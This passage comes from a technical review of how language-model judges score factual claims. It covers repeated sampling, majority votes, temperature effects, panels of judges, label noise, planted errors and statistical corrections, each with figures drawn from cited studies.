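| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3%, 38.9% | 4.0%, 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6%, 25.0% | 18.0%, 13.0% |

Listing the evidence clearly helped only gpt-oss-120b tell conflicting evidence from one-sided evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly just answered "conflicting" more often, which looks like an improvement on this sample because more than half of it has conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC's development set, however, has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the same rates, listing the evidence there would lead GPT-5.6 Terra to give about 4 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but to wrongly label about 47 more one-sided claims "conflicting".

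The labels are also unreliable. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged three to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, and they chose different claims.

A model can find a qualification and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. After listing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list contained evidence against the verdict. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. In the stroke example, a scorer could therefore quote both sentences and still accept the claim.

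The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the lists. Xu's standard prompt includes a detailed definition of "conflicting" and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to one side. When the prompt only briefly defined the four labels, each of the four judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighted chain-of-thought on question answering. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags around the facts it uses. The prompt includes eight worked examples of this format, and the comparison prompt has the same examples without tags. Across five models, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on most groups of tasks, and by about 11 points on puzzles and mathematics problems altered to mislead models that rely on familiar solutions. The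 gains were only 0.9 and 1.3 points on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, the closest of these tasks to checking a claim against a text.

The answers also became more stable. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of questions that got the same answer in all five runs rose from 84.8% to 87.3% on one reading-comprehension set and from 51.2% to 62.4% on a set of logic puzzles.

Marking the right facts may explain only part of the improvement. Repeating the question without tags helped a little. When Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the tags in the worked examples, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but stayed 1.2 points above ordinary chain-of-thought.

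### Easier to check is not the same as more accurate

Quotations might be useful even if they don't improve the score, because they let someone else check it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a procedure based on this idea. Two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program confirms that each quotation exists. Another call judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. The program then derives a verdict from the accepted quotations, or abstains if there are none.

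With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the procedure alone was right on 164 of the 300 claims, while a single call to the same model was right on 186. The procedure abstained on 132 claims, including many that the single call got right. Using the procedure's verdict where it had one and the single call's verdict elsewhere raised the total to 195. A majority vote of five ordinary calls reached 196 with about the same number of tokens. The procedure's extra calls therefore improved accuracy no more than repeating the ordinary call did, though they also produced a record of quotations.

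That record can be misleading. When the researchers withheld the real evidence, the procedure still issued verdicts on 38 claims, each backed by a genuine quotation from a passage written for another claim. Of these verdicts, 28 matched the correct label, so the passages were often relevant, but not always. For example, the procedure quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 to reject the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

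A person would catch that mistake at once, but visible evidence can also make people less careful. Nguyen and colleagues gave 63 students up to two minutes per answer to judge whether models' answers were correct. Some students saw the highlighted version and others the same text without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
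| Correct answers recognised | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

At these rates, highlights raise the reviewers' overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Many systems are that accurate, but highlights would still make reviewers miss more of the wrong answers, which is a problem if their job is to catch them. The answers were solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, so the effect on people who review factual claims could be smaller or larger.

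Before a person sees the quotation, a program can use string matching to check that the words appear in the source, and a small entailment model can estimate whether they support the claim. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues used such a model to rank report-writing systems by how often their cited documents supported their statements. This ranking agreed with the human one better than any other competitor's did (a rank correlation of 0.56), although that is better evidence about averages over many statements than about single claims. The entailment model also needs the surrounding paragraph. Given only the first sentence about the stroke trial, it would probably accept the claim too.

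## How much does repeated sampling improve the score?

Calling a scorer again with the same prompt gives it no new information about the claim. Repeated sampling can only reduce the part of the error that varies between calls, so it helps more when that part is larger.

### Random variation and fixed error

The score that claim i receives on call j has three parts:

s(i, j) = y(i) + b(i) + e(i, j),

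where y(i) is the correct score, b(i) is the scorer's fixed error on that claim, and e(i, j) is random variation that averages out to zero. If the random part has a standard deviation of σ(i) and the calls are independent, the average of k calls has an expected squared error of

b(i)² + σ(i)²/k.

Suppose a judge scores two false claims that should both get 0. Its scores for the first average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its scores for the second average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging five calls reduces the expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.028 for the first claim, but only from 0.65 to 0.642 for the second. The claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian is probably like the second, because his name suggests the same wrong answer on every call.

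The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect on reliability. If r is the reliability of a single call, measured for example by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the average of k calls has a reliability of

R(k) = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.60 and five calls, the formula gives 3/3.4, or 0.88. Two calls give 0.75, three give 0.82 and ten give 0.94, so most of the improvement comes from the first few repeats. The formula assumes that the calls are independent and equally noisy.

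Fixed errors repeat from call to call, so the formula counts them as signal, and a reliability of 0.88 doesn't mean that the scores are 88% correct. If single scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, raising the reliability from 0.60 to 0.88 raises that correlation to 0.48, and more calls can't raise it above 0.52.

### What a majority vote does

For Boolean verdicts, the same limit appears as a threshold at 50%. If each verdict on a claim is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five are correct is

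10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance that one verdict is correct | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting helps on claims that the scorer usually gets right and hurts on claims that it usually gets wrong, so the overall effect depends on how the errors are spread over the claims. A scorer with a 70% chance of being right on every claim reaches 84% accuracy with five votes. A scorer that is always right on 70% of the claims and always wrong on the other 30% has the same accuracy on a single call, but it stays at 70% with voting.

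Real scorers lie between these extremes. In the fact-checking study that tested quotation procedures, the majority verdict from five calls was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single call. If the chance of a correct verdict had been 62% for every claim, the majority would have been right on at least 215. The judge must therefore have repeated most of its errors across calls.

### Mean, majority or expected score

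Averaging five Boolean verdicts gives six possible scores instead of the two from a majority vote. This may explain part of the gain from five calls in Chen and colleagues' test of sixteen prompts. The mean also estimates the expected score, which for a Boolean prompt is the probability that the model answers "true". If the provider exposes that probability and the model doesn't reason first, one call is enough, because repeating it would return almost exactly the same number.

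The table shows how often each method ranks a true claim above a false one, with half credit for ties. Each percentage is the chance that one call returns "true".

| Method | True claim 90%, false claim 60% | True claim 70%, false claim 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Majority of five | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Mean of five | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Exact probability | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, the majority vote is almost useless because the scorer usually accepts both claims, and voting makes it accept both more often. The mean still distinguishes a claim accepted in all five verdicts from one accepted in three. It is a rough estimate, though, because with a true acceptance probability of 0.7, the mean of five verdicts has a standard error of 0.20.

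If the model reasons first, several calls are useful even when the program can read the probabilities, because most of the variation may come from differences between lines of reasoning, as in the example of the company that paused sales. When this happens, averaging the probabilities is only slightly better than averaging the printed verdicts.

### ChainPoll

Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating language models, developed an early method that averaged Boolean verdicts. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether a response contained a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement. The prompt asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning before a yes or no. They ran it several times, typically five, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. Because "yes" meant that the response contained a hallucination, the score would have to be subtracted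 from 1 to give a score for accuracy.

The test covered four sets of responses, two checked against supplied documents and two against general knowledge. ChainPoll's AUROC averaged 0.781. The next best method, which compared a response with 20 fresh answers to the same prompt, averaged 0.673, and a GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval averaged 0.579.

These figures don't show how much the polling contributed, because ChainPoll also differed from G-Eval in its prompt, its Boolean format and its use of reasoning before the verdict, and the main results include no single-call version of ChainPoll. Friel and Sanyal mention that Boolean judgments beat numeric scores in early experiments even with one call, which suggests that some of the advantage did not come from repetition. ChainPoll also judged whole responses, so its AUROC may not carry over to single claims.

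Galileo argues in its documentation that repetition works because valid arguments all lead to the right answer, while invalid ones can lead to any answer. This is a good argument for mathematics problems, where mistakes produce many different wrong numbers and the right one stands out. It is much weaker for yes/no questions, because they have only one wrong answer and every mistaken response gives it.

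### How much verdicts vary between calls

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this variation on SummaC, a collection of more than 5,000 summaries that people had labelled as factually consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Three open models each gave every summary a Boolean verdict in three runs at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the agreement between the runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and the balanced accuracy of a single run (on average), the majority verdict of the three runs, and a run without random sampling.

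| Judge | Alpha | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between models. A single call to Qwen was 18 points more accurate than three calls to Llama, even though Llama had the most random variation for voting to remove. Asking the judges to reason step by step, or adding ten worked examples to the prompt, left alpha practically unchanged.

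A run without sampling is probably about as accurate as a single run with sampling, and voting can be more accurate than either. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence is thin because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates how many calls a stable verdict takes. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each chose the better of two responses on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task went against its own majority. *The Coin Flip Judge?* then measured how often fewer calls gave the same majority as all 50.

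| Tasks | Calls for 90% agreement | Calls for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable tasks | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable tasks | 15 | more than 50 |

A single call agreed with the majority verdict of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took an average of 11 calls, which is nearly four times what the stable tasks needed and far too few for the unstable ones. If a judge is almost evenly split, the majority of 50 calls is close to random, so there is little point in trying to reproduce it. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so these figures measure agreement with the 50-call verdict, not accuracy.

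A claim scorer may need fewer calls than this. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the program shuffled their order between calls, so position bias may have caused some of the reversals. On the three tasks that tested knowledge, fewer than 5% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict.

The same judges also rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five scores would raise these to 0.87 and 0.94. A typical score varied between calls with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which averaging five calls would reduce to about 0.27.

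### Why averages barely move

Individual scores can change between runs while a benchmark's average barely changes, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. If each of n scores varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, their average varies with a standard deviation of σ/√n.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the awards that a film won. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, compares each listed item with its counterpart in a reference list. It graded the answers of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7.

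Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score in all five runs. The benchmark averages differed by at most 0.0017 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 9,045 answers, single scores that varied with a standard deviation of about 0.07 would produce a range of that size.

The share of identical scores probably overstates how consistent the judge is on difficult cases. About 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers scored 0, many of them presumably because nothing in the list was close to correct. If those scores never changed, the scores of about 23% of the other answers must have changed at least once.

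The arithmetic is similar in *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, although its samples had only 200 answers. A single answer's score varied across ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. Averaging over 200 answers should reduce this to less than 0.004. Even the least stable of the four averages had a 95% interval only 0.021 wide.

Errors cancel in an average only if they are independent. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had other models grade Claude Opus 4.6's answers, the average score changed by up to 0.016, about twenty times as much as it had across reruns. A judge that scores slightly too high does so in all 9,045 cases, so adding more questions doesn't reduce the error.

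### The role of temperature

Much of the variation between calls comes from the temperature setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in a preregistered study of essay grading. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of them also graded a subset of up to 125 essays at a temperature of 0.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. The average grade hardly changed, moving by no more than 9 points for any judge.

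Lowering the temperature is therefore the easiest way to make scores repeatable, but it leaves the fixed error unchanged. It also limits what repeated sampling can show about the model's doubt. In the earlier example of a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, the mean of many verdicts approaches 0.88 at that temperature, but 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the mean is 1. A temperature near 1 is better when the mean is meant to reflect the model's doubt.

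Even at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, repeated runs can give different outputs because the probabilities themselves can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the provider's server is processing. These small changes affect which token is chosen only when the top two are almost equally probable. If the model is writing out its reasoning, everything after that token may change as well.

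A judge's verdicts can still vary substantially at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly over ten calls. The judge in *MÖVE* also varied at temperature 0, even with a fixed random seed, which is supposed to make sampling repeatable.

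### Repeats, rewordings or different models

Averaging five scores from the same prompt reduces only random variation. Averaging over five wordings of the prompt also reduces errors that depend on the phrasing, and averaging over five different models reduces errors peculiar to one model. None of these methods removes an error that all the models share.

In Sunkavalli's data, differences in overall severity between judges had a variance of 4,048 squared points, their disagreements about particular essays and exam questions had 3,716, and differences between repeats had only 1,877. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how far a score would typically lie from the average of a very large panel of similar judges. The last column leaves out each judge's overall severity, which doesn't affect how a single judge ranks essays.

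| Calls | Typical distance | Without severity |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 98 points | 75 points |
| One judge, five calls | 90 points | 64 points |
| Five judges, one call each | 44 points | 33 points |

Five judges appear far better than five repeats, but the table measures how far grades are from other models' grades, not their accuracy. The twelve judges' grades averaged 88 points below human markers' grades, so a larger panel would converge on a grade that is too low by human standards. Essay grading is also more subjective than checking a claim, and judges may differ less in severity when they check facts.

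In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) examined shared errors on a task much closer to checking claims. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI by whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

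k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

The models were wrong on 9% of the pairs where all nine agreed, but the majority was wrong on 37% of the pairs where at least one model dissented, so agreement was still useful. Some of these errors may be in the labels, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

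The best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8% of the pairs, almost the same as the panel. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best model requires labelled examples, and the panel was 4.5 points more accurate on MNLI than a model picked at random, since the nine models averaged 67.5%. A team that has labelled examples would do better to choose a good judge than to add mediocre ones.

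Having the models reason first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Changing the wording for all nine models barely changed the correlation. That result is about agreement between models, so it doesn't show whether averaging one model's verdicts over several wordings would help.

The evidence on rewording is more limited. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten tasks, with 20 calls per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In those cases, repeating only one prompt would have made its verdict look settled, even though the other prompt gave a different one. Sun and colleagues found that combining ten paraphrases improved the ranking for some models and worsened it for others.

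A benchmark's average score can draw on several models without extra calls. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates through the judges so that each scores an equal share of the material and their differences in severity cancel out. With five calls per item on MT-Bench, it found that rotation cut the variance of the average by 27% to 40% compared with picking a judge at random. Rotation is less suitable for filtering claims, because judges of different severity could score two claims in the same answer.

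The one practical advantage of repeats is that they can be several times cheaper than using different models when the text is long and the reply is short. According to Galileo, OpenAI charges for the prompt only once when a program requests several replies to it together. Different models have to process the text separately. With a reference text of 3,000 tokens and replies of 150, five replies requested together would use 3,750 billed tokens, while five separate calls would use 15,750.

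### Which claims to repeat

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) shows that dividing a fixed number of calls equally among claims is wasteful when some claims' scores are noisier than others. To minimise the total variance, the number of calls for each claim should be proportional to the standard deviation of its scores.

Suppose a Boolean scorer returns "true" 99% of the time for each of 90 clear claims and 50% of the time for each of 10 borderline ones. Dividing 500 calls equally gives each claim 5. Giving about 4 to each clear claim and 18 to each borderline one minimizes the total variance, reducing it by 43%. Nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand, but a program can start with two or three calls per claim and continue only for claims whose answers differ.

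This procedure finds only verdicts that change between calls. If the scorer accepts a false claim every time, the claim gets no extra calls, and they wouldn't help. If the verdicts on a claim stay evenly split, more calls only measure the split more precisely. A different model or a person is then more likely to settle the question than ten more calls to the same model.

For a benchmark's average, new items are usually worth more than repeats. If true scores differ between items with a standard deviation of S, and repeated calls vary with a standard deviation of w, scoring M randomly chosen items R times each gives an average with a variance of approximately

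S²/M + w²/(MR).

With S = 0.4, w = 0.2 and 1,000 calls, scoring 1,000 items once gives a standard error of 0.014, and scoring 200 items five times gives 0.029. The second term is the same in both cases because both use 1,000 calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a more general version for comparisons between prompts, in which some kinds of call noise shrink faster with repeats. Once the judge has scored every item in the benchmark, the first term disappears, and only repeats can reduce the remaining random error.

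## How can a scorer be set up and checked for a new use?

The best prompt has varied by model and material, so a team with a new use has to test scorers on its own claims. Suppose a publisher wants to check 1,000 model-written answers, with about 20 claims each, against the documents they describe. The publisher needs written rules, a few hundred labelled claims and a saved copy of every scorer reply.

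### Write down what counts as supported

The first decision is which reference text to use. In an October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and against each person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia, which supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported.

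Their rules for human annotators are a good starting point for the second decision, which is what the labels mean. A claim is supported if the evidence states or clearly implies every part of it, including names, dates and numbers. It is not supported if the evidence contradicts any part. Everything else is "cannot tell", including claims the evidence only partly covers. Annotators may not use their own knowledge, and evidence about a different person with the same name counts neither for nor against a claim.

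Rules matter even more for claims that interpret a text. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about customer-service conversations, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Two annotators working without rules agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. The researchers then told annotators to check each claim in pieces. For this example, the conversation has to mention a plan and a dentist, at least imply that the customer chose the plan, and give some evidence that the dentist was the reason. With these rules, kappa rose to 0.58.

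Agreement reached 0.82 only after the researchers dropped claims that people could reasonably judge either way. Much of that gain is automatic, because dropping disputed claims always raises agreement. The published dataset keeps 410 claims and leaves out 84 disputed ones. Real use will still include disputed claims, so it is better to put them in a separate group and report results with and without them.

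### Label enough claims of both kinds

In Chen and colleagues' label check, the 77% agreement on 200 claims has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/200)). Halving that margin would take 800 claims.

The number of claims of the rarer kind usually limits how precisely a team can measure a scorer's errors. *FECT* has 345 factual claims and 65 non-factual ones, so if a scorer wrongly accepts 30% of the non-factual claims, the margin of error is 11 points either way. A team can find more false claims by labelling extra claims that an early version of the scorer rejected, but the sample then no longer has the same mix as the full set. The team has to weight the results back to the original mix before reporting overall accuracy.

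Amatya and colleagues sampled in this way when they audited their automatic verifier. Two of them labelled 300 claims, spread evenly over the verifier's verdicts, and agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled for support. Where they agreed, the verifier was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It had accepted about 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's rates held there, the share of claims actually supported would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 57%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the claims on which the two annotators disagreed, but it shows that the raw figure could be much too low.

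### Check the labels too

Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the 1,749 examples they collected from fact-checking benchmarks had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Four models judged every example, and three model judges then assessed the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted the human label. That left 344 examples for people to inspect. With two annotators each spending about four minutes per example, the first round took roughly 46 hours of work. Inspecting the whole set would have taken about 233.

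After the labels were corrected, the small verifier MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models. However, the correction method looks for mistakes only where a model's verdict differs from the label, so it misses mistakes that the models share with the annotators. This also tends to favour models that resemble the four it used. People could recheck a random sample of the remaining labels to estimate how many mistakes it missed.

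Even random label errors make a scorer look worse than it is. A formula in Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, gives

observed AUROC = (a − b) × true AUROC + (1 − a + b)/2,

where a is the share of claims labelled true that really are true, and b is the share of claims labelled false that really are true. Suppose half the claims are true and annotators flip 10% of the labels in each class at random. Then a is 0.9, b is 0.1, and a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.82. If 85% of the claims are true, the same flipping rate does more damage, because 39% of the claims labelled false are then really true. The AUROC appears as 0.74.

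Random labeling errors shrink the measured gap between two scorers but don't reverse it on average. With balanced classes, for example, AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 can appear as 0.82 and 0.78. Systematic errors can reverse the order. If annotators keep missing evidence in long documents, a scorer that finds it will get a lower measured AUROC than one that doesn't.

### Compare a few prompts on the same claims

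Suppose the publisher has 400 labelled claims. It can use 200 to choose a prompt and a threshold and keep the other 200 for a final test. All claims from one answer should go into the same half, because they share a document and often share mistakes.

Four prompts, each run about five times, are enough to begin with, for example Boolean and numeric versions with and without reasoning. Shin and colleagues made a similar comparison with 17 models, running each prompt ten times. Their detailed prompts contained the annotators' rules. The table gives the average F1 score for detecting non-factual claims.

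| Model | Basic prompt | Basic, reasoning first | Detailed prompt | Detailed, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With reasoning, the detailed rules raised GPT-4o's score by 8 points and lowered Claude's by 10. A team that tested only GPT-4o would have chosen a bad prompt for Claude. The researchers adjusted the layout of the detailed prompt for o1, which may explain part of o1's lead.

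The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 or less, so ten runs give a precise average for these claims. Repeated runs don't show how the scores would change with different claims. If a scorer catches 80% of the 65 non-factual claims, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, however many times the scorer runs.

Testing the prompts on the same claims makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose prompt A is right on 170 of 200 claims and prompt B on 160. McNemar's test uses only the claims that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on 12 and B alone on 2, two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.3% of the time. If the split is 18 to 8, A still leads by ten claims, but the chance rises to 8%. The five runs should be combined into one verdict per claim before the test, because the 1,000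 results are not independent.

### Set the threshold, then test it once

The winning prompt's lead is probably partly luck, and the threshold fits the claims used to choose it, so only the second half of the sample can give a fair estimate of how the scorer will perform.

Suppose the publisher wants at most 5% of accepted claims to be false. In the second half, 150 claims pass the threshold and 6 of them (4%) are false. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8.5%, so the scorer may well miss the target. If the team raises the threshold after seeing this result, it needs new labelled claims for the next test.

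### Find out why a scorer fails

Different faults can produce the same poor result, and averaging several calls helps only with random variation and ties.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Verdicts on the same saved claims change between runs | More calls per claim |
| Leniency | The same false claims pass in every run | A stricter threshold, clearer rules or another model |
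| Ties | True and false claims share the score at the threshold | Expected scores or an average of several calls |
| Parsing errors | The recorded score doesn't match the saved reply | A simpler output format, and a retry when parsing fails |
| Inconsistent extraction | Results change when a model extracts the claims again, but not when it rescores a saved list | One saved claim list for all comparisons |

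Parsing is worth checking first because it takes little effort and parsing errors can look like a fault in the model. If a program can't read 8% of the replies and records them as "false", a scorer that accepts 90% of true claims will seem to accept only 83%.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report that they had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't save the raw replies. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from first-round verdicts that the program failed to read.

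Claim extraction is easy to overlook because it happens before scoring. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half had identical claim lists in both runs. This measure is strict because a single changed claim makes two lists differ. The biographies had about 27 claims each, so if each claim had only a 3% chance of changing, 44% of the lists would be identical.

Small changes in how a text is split into claims can still change its score. Metropolitansky and Larson, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". If the reference text confirms only California's ban, this sentence scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim and 1 out of 2 when split by state. Adding the claim that at least one state has a ban makes it 2 out of 3. They point out that there is no natural place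 to stop extracting claims, since one could also extract "California exists".

Rescoring saved lists of claims separates scoring noise from extraction noise. If an answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 when a saved list is rescored and 0.05 when a model extracts the claims afresh each time, extraction alone contributes a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²), or 0.04, which more scorer calls can't reduce.

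The team also needs a rule for answers with no claims. One of Amatya and colleagues' trained models often gave one-word answers. Its average precision on general questions was 0.10 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 when the program left them out.

### Plant errors on purpose

When false claims are scarce, a team can make some by altering true ones. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite correct answers in five versions. The first is a faithful paraphrase, and each later version contains more factual errors. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, and the last has the colonies escaping Spanish rule. A good scorer should give each version a lower score than the one before.

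Gatti Pinheiro's summary, also titled *Can We Trust the Judges?*, reports results for 100 questions. When Llama 3.3 70B rated whole answers directly, the rank correlation between the amount of error and the score was −0.86, where −1 is perfect. When the same model split the answers into claims and an entailment model checked each one, the correlation was −0.94. This test varies the share of wrong facts in an answer, which is almost exactly what a claim-by-claim score measures, so it somewhat favours the second method.

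Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The version with the August date still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a scorer could notice the contradiction without a reference text. In a blind comparison, reviewers usually had no preference between the model's altered answers and an expert's. But Gharsallah and colleagues also note that BUMP, an earlier test, used human-written errors because model-written ones were systematically different. Planted errors can therefore expose a weakness in a scorer but can't show what share of natural errors it accepts.

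Another method changes the reference text but not the claim. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model picks one value that appears in both the answer and its source passages, then replaces it everywhere in the passages. For example, if the year a factory opened is changed from 1998 to 2003 in the passages, the scorer should reject the claim that it opened in 1998. A scorer that accepts the claim is probably relying on memory. Any remaining mention of 1998 in the passages would spoil the test by giving the scorer a reason to accept the claim.

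The team should also test the scorer with changes that ought not to affect its scores. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses paraphrases, new layouts, and longer and shorter versions with the same meaning. If a scorer lowers its score for 80 of 100 claims with planted errors but also for 30 of 100 harmless paraphrases, part of its apparent skill at detecting errors is a reaction to changed wording.

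### Correct the overall share

If the publisher wants to know what share of all its claims are true, it can correct for the scorer's known error rates. Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of true claims, rejects 70% of false ones, and marks 80% of 1,000 new claims true. If θ is the real share of true claims, then 0.80 = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.50/0.60, or 83%. The general formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

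θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share marked true, q₁ is the share of true claims accepted and q₀ is the share of false claims rejected.

The raw figure was too low because the scorer wrongly rejected about 83 true claims and wrongly accepted only 50 false ones. The scorer is more likely to err on a false claim than on a true one, but there were many more true claims. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 75% of the claims are true.

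The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the margin is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where n is the number of new claims, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled false and true claims. With 100 of each, the corrected share is 83% with a margin of 9.5 points.

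That is worse than not using the scorer at all. If people labelled 200 claims drawn at random and counted the true ones, the margin would be about 5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a scorer equally accurate on true and false claims, the correction can beat plain counting only if that accuracy is above about 85%, even with unlimited new claims. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot responses was good enough.

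A method called PPI++ uses both sources of information. It starts with the share of true claims that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it according to how the scorer's acceptance rate differs between that sample and the new claims:

estimate = human share + λ × (scorer's share on new claims − scorer's share on the sample).

The weight λ is larger when the scorer agrees more closely with people. In this example the best weight is about 0.43, and the margin falls to 4.4 points. But the labelled sample has to resemble the new claims. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the share of true claims changes, as long as the scorer's error rates stay the same. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which reduces the average squared error by up to about 9% when labels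 are very scarce.

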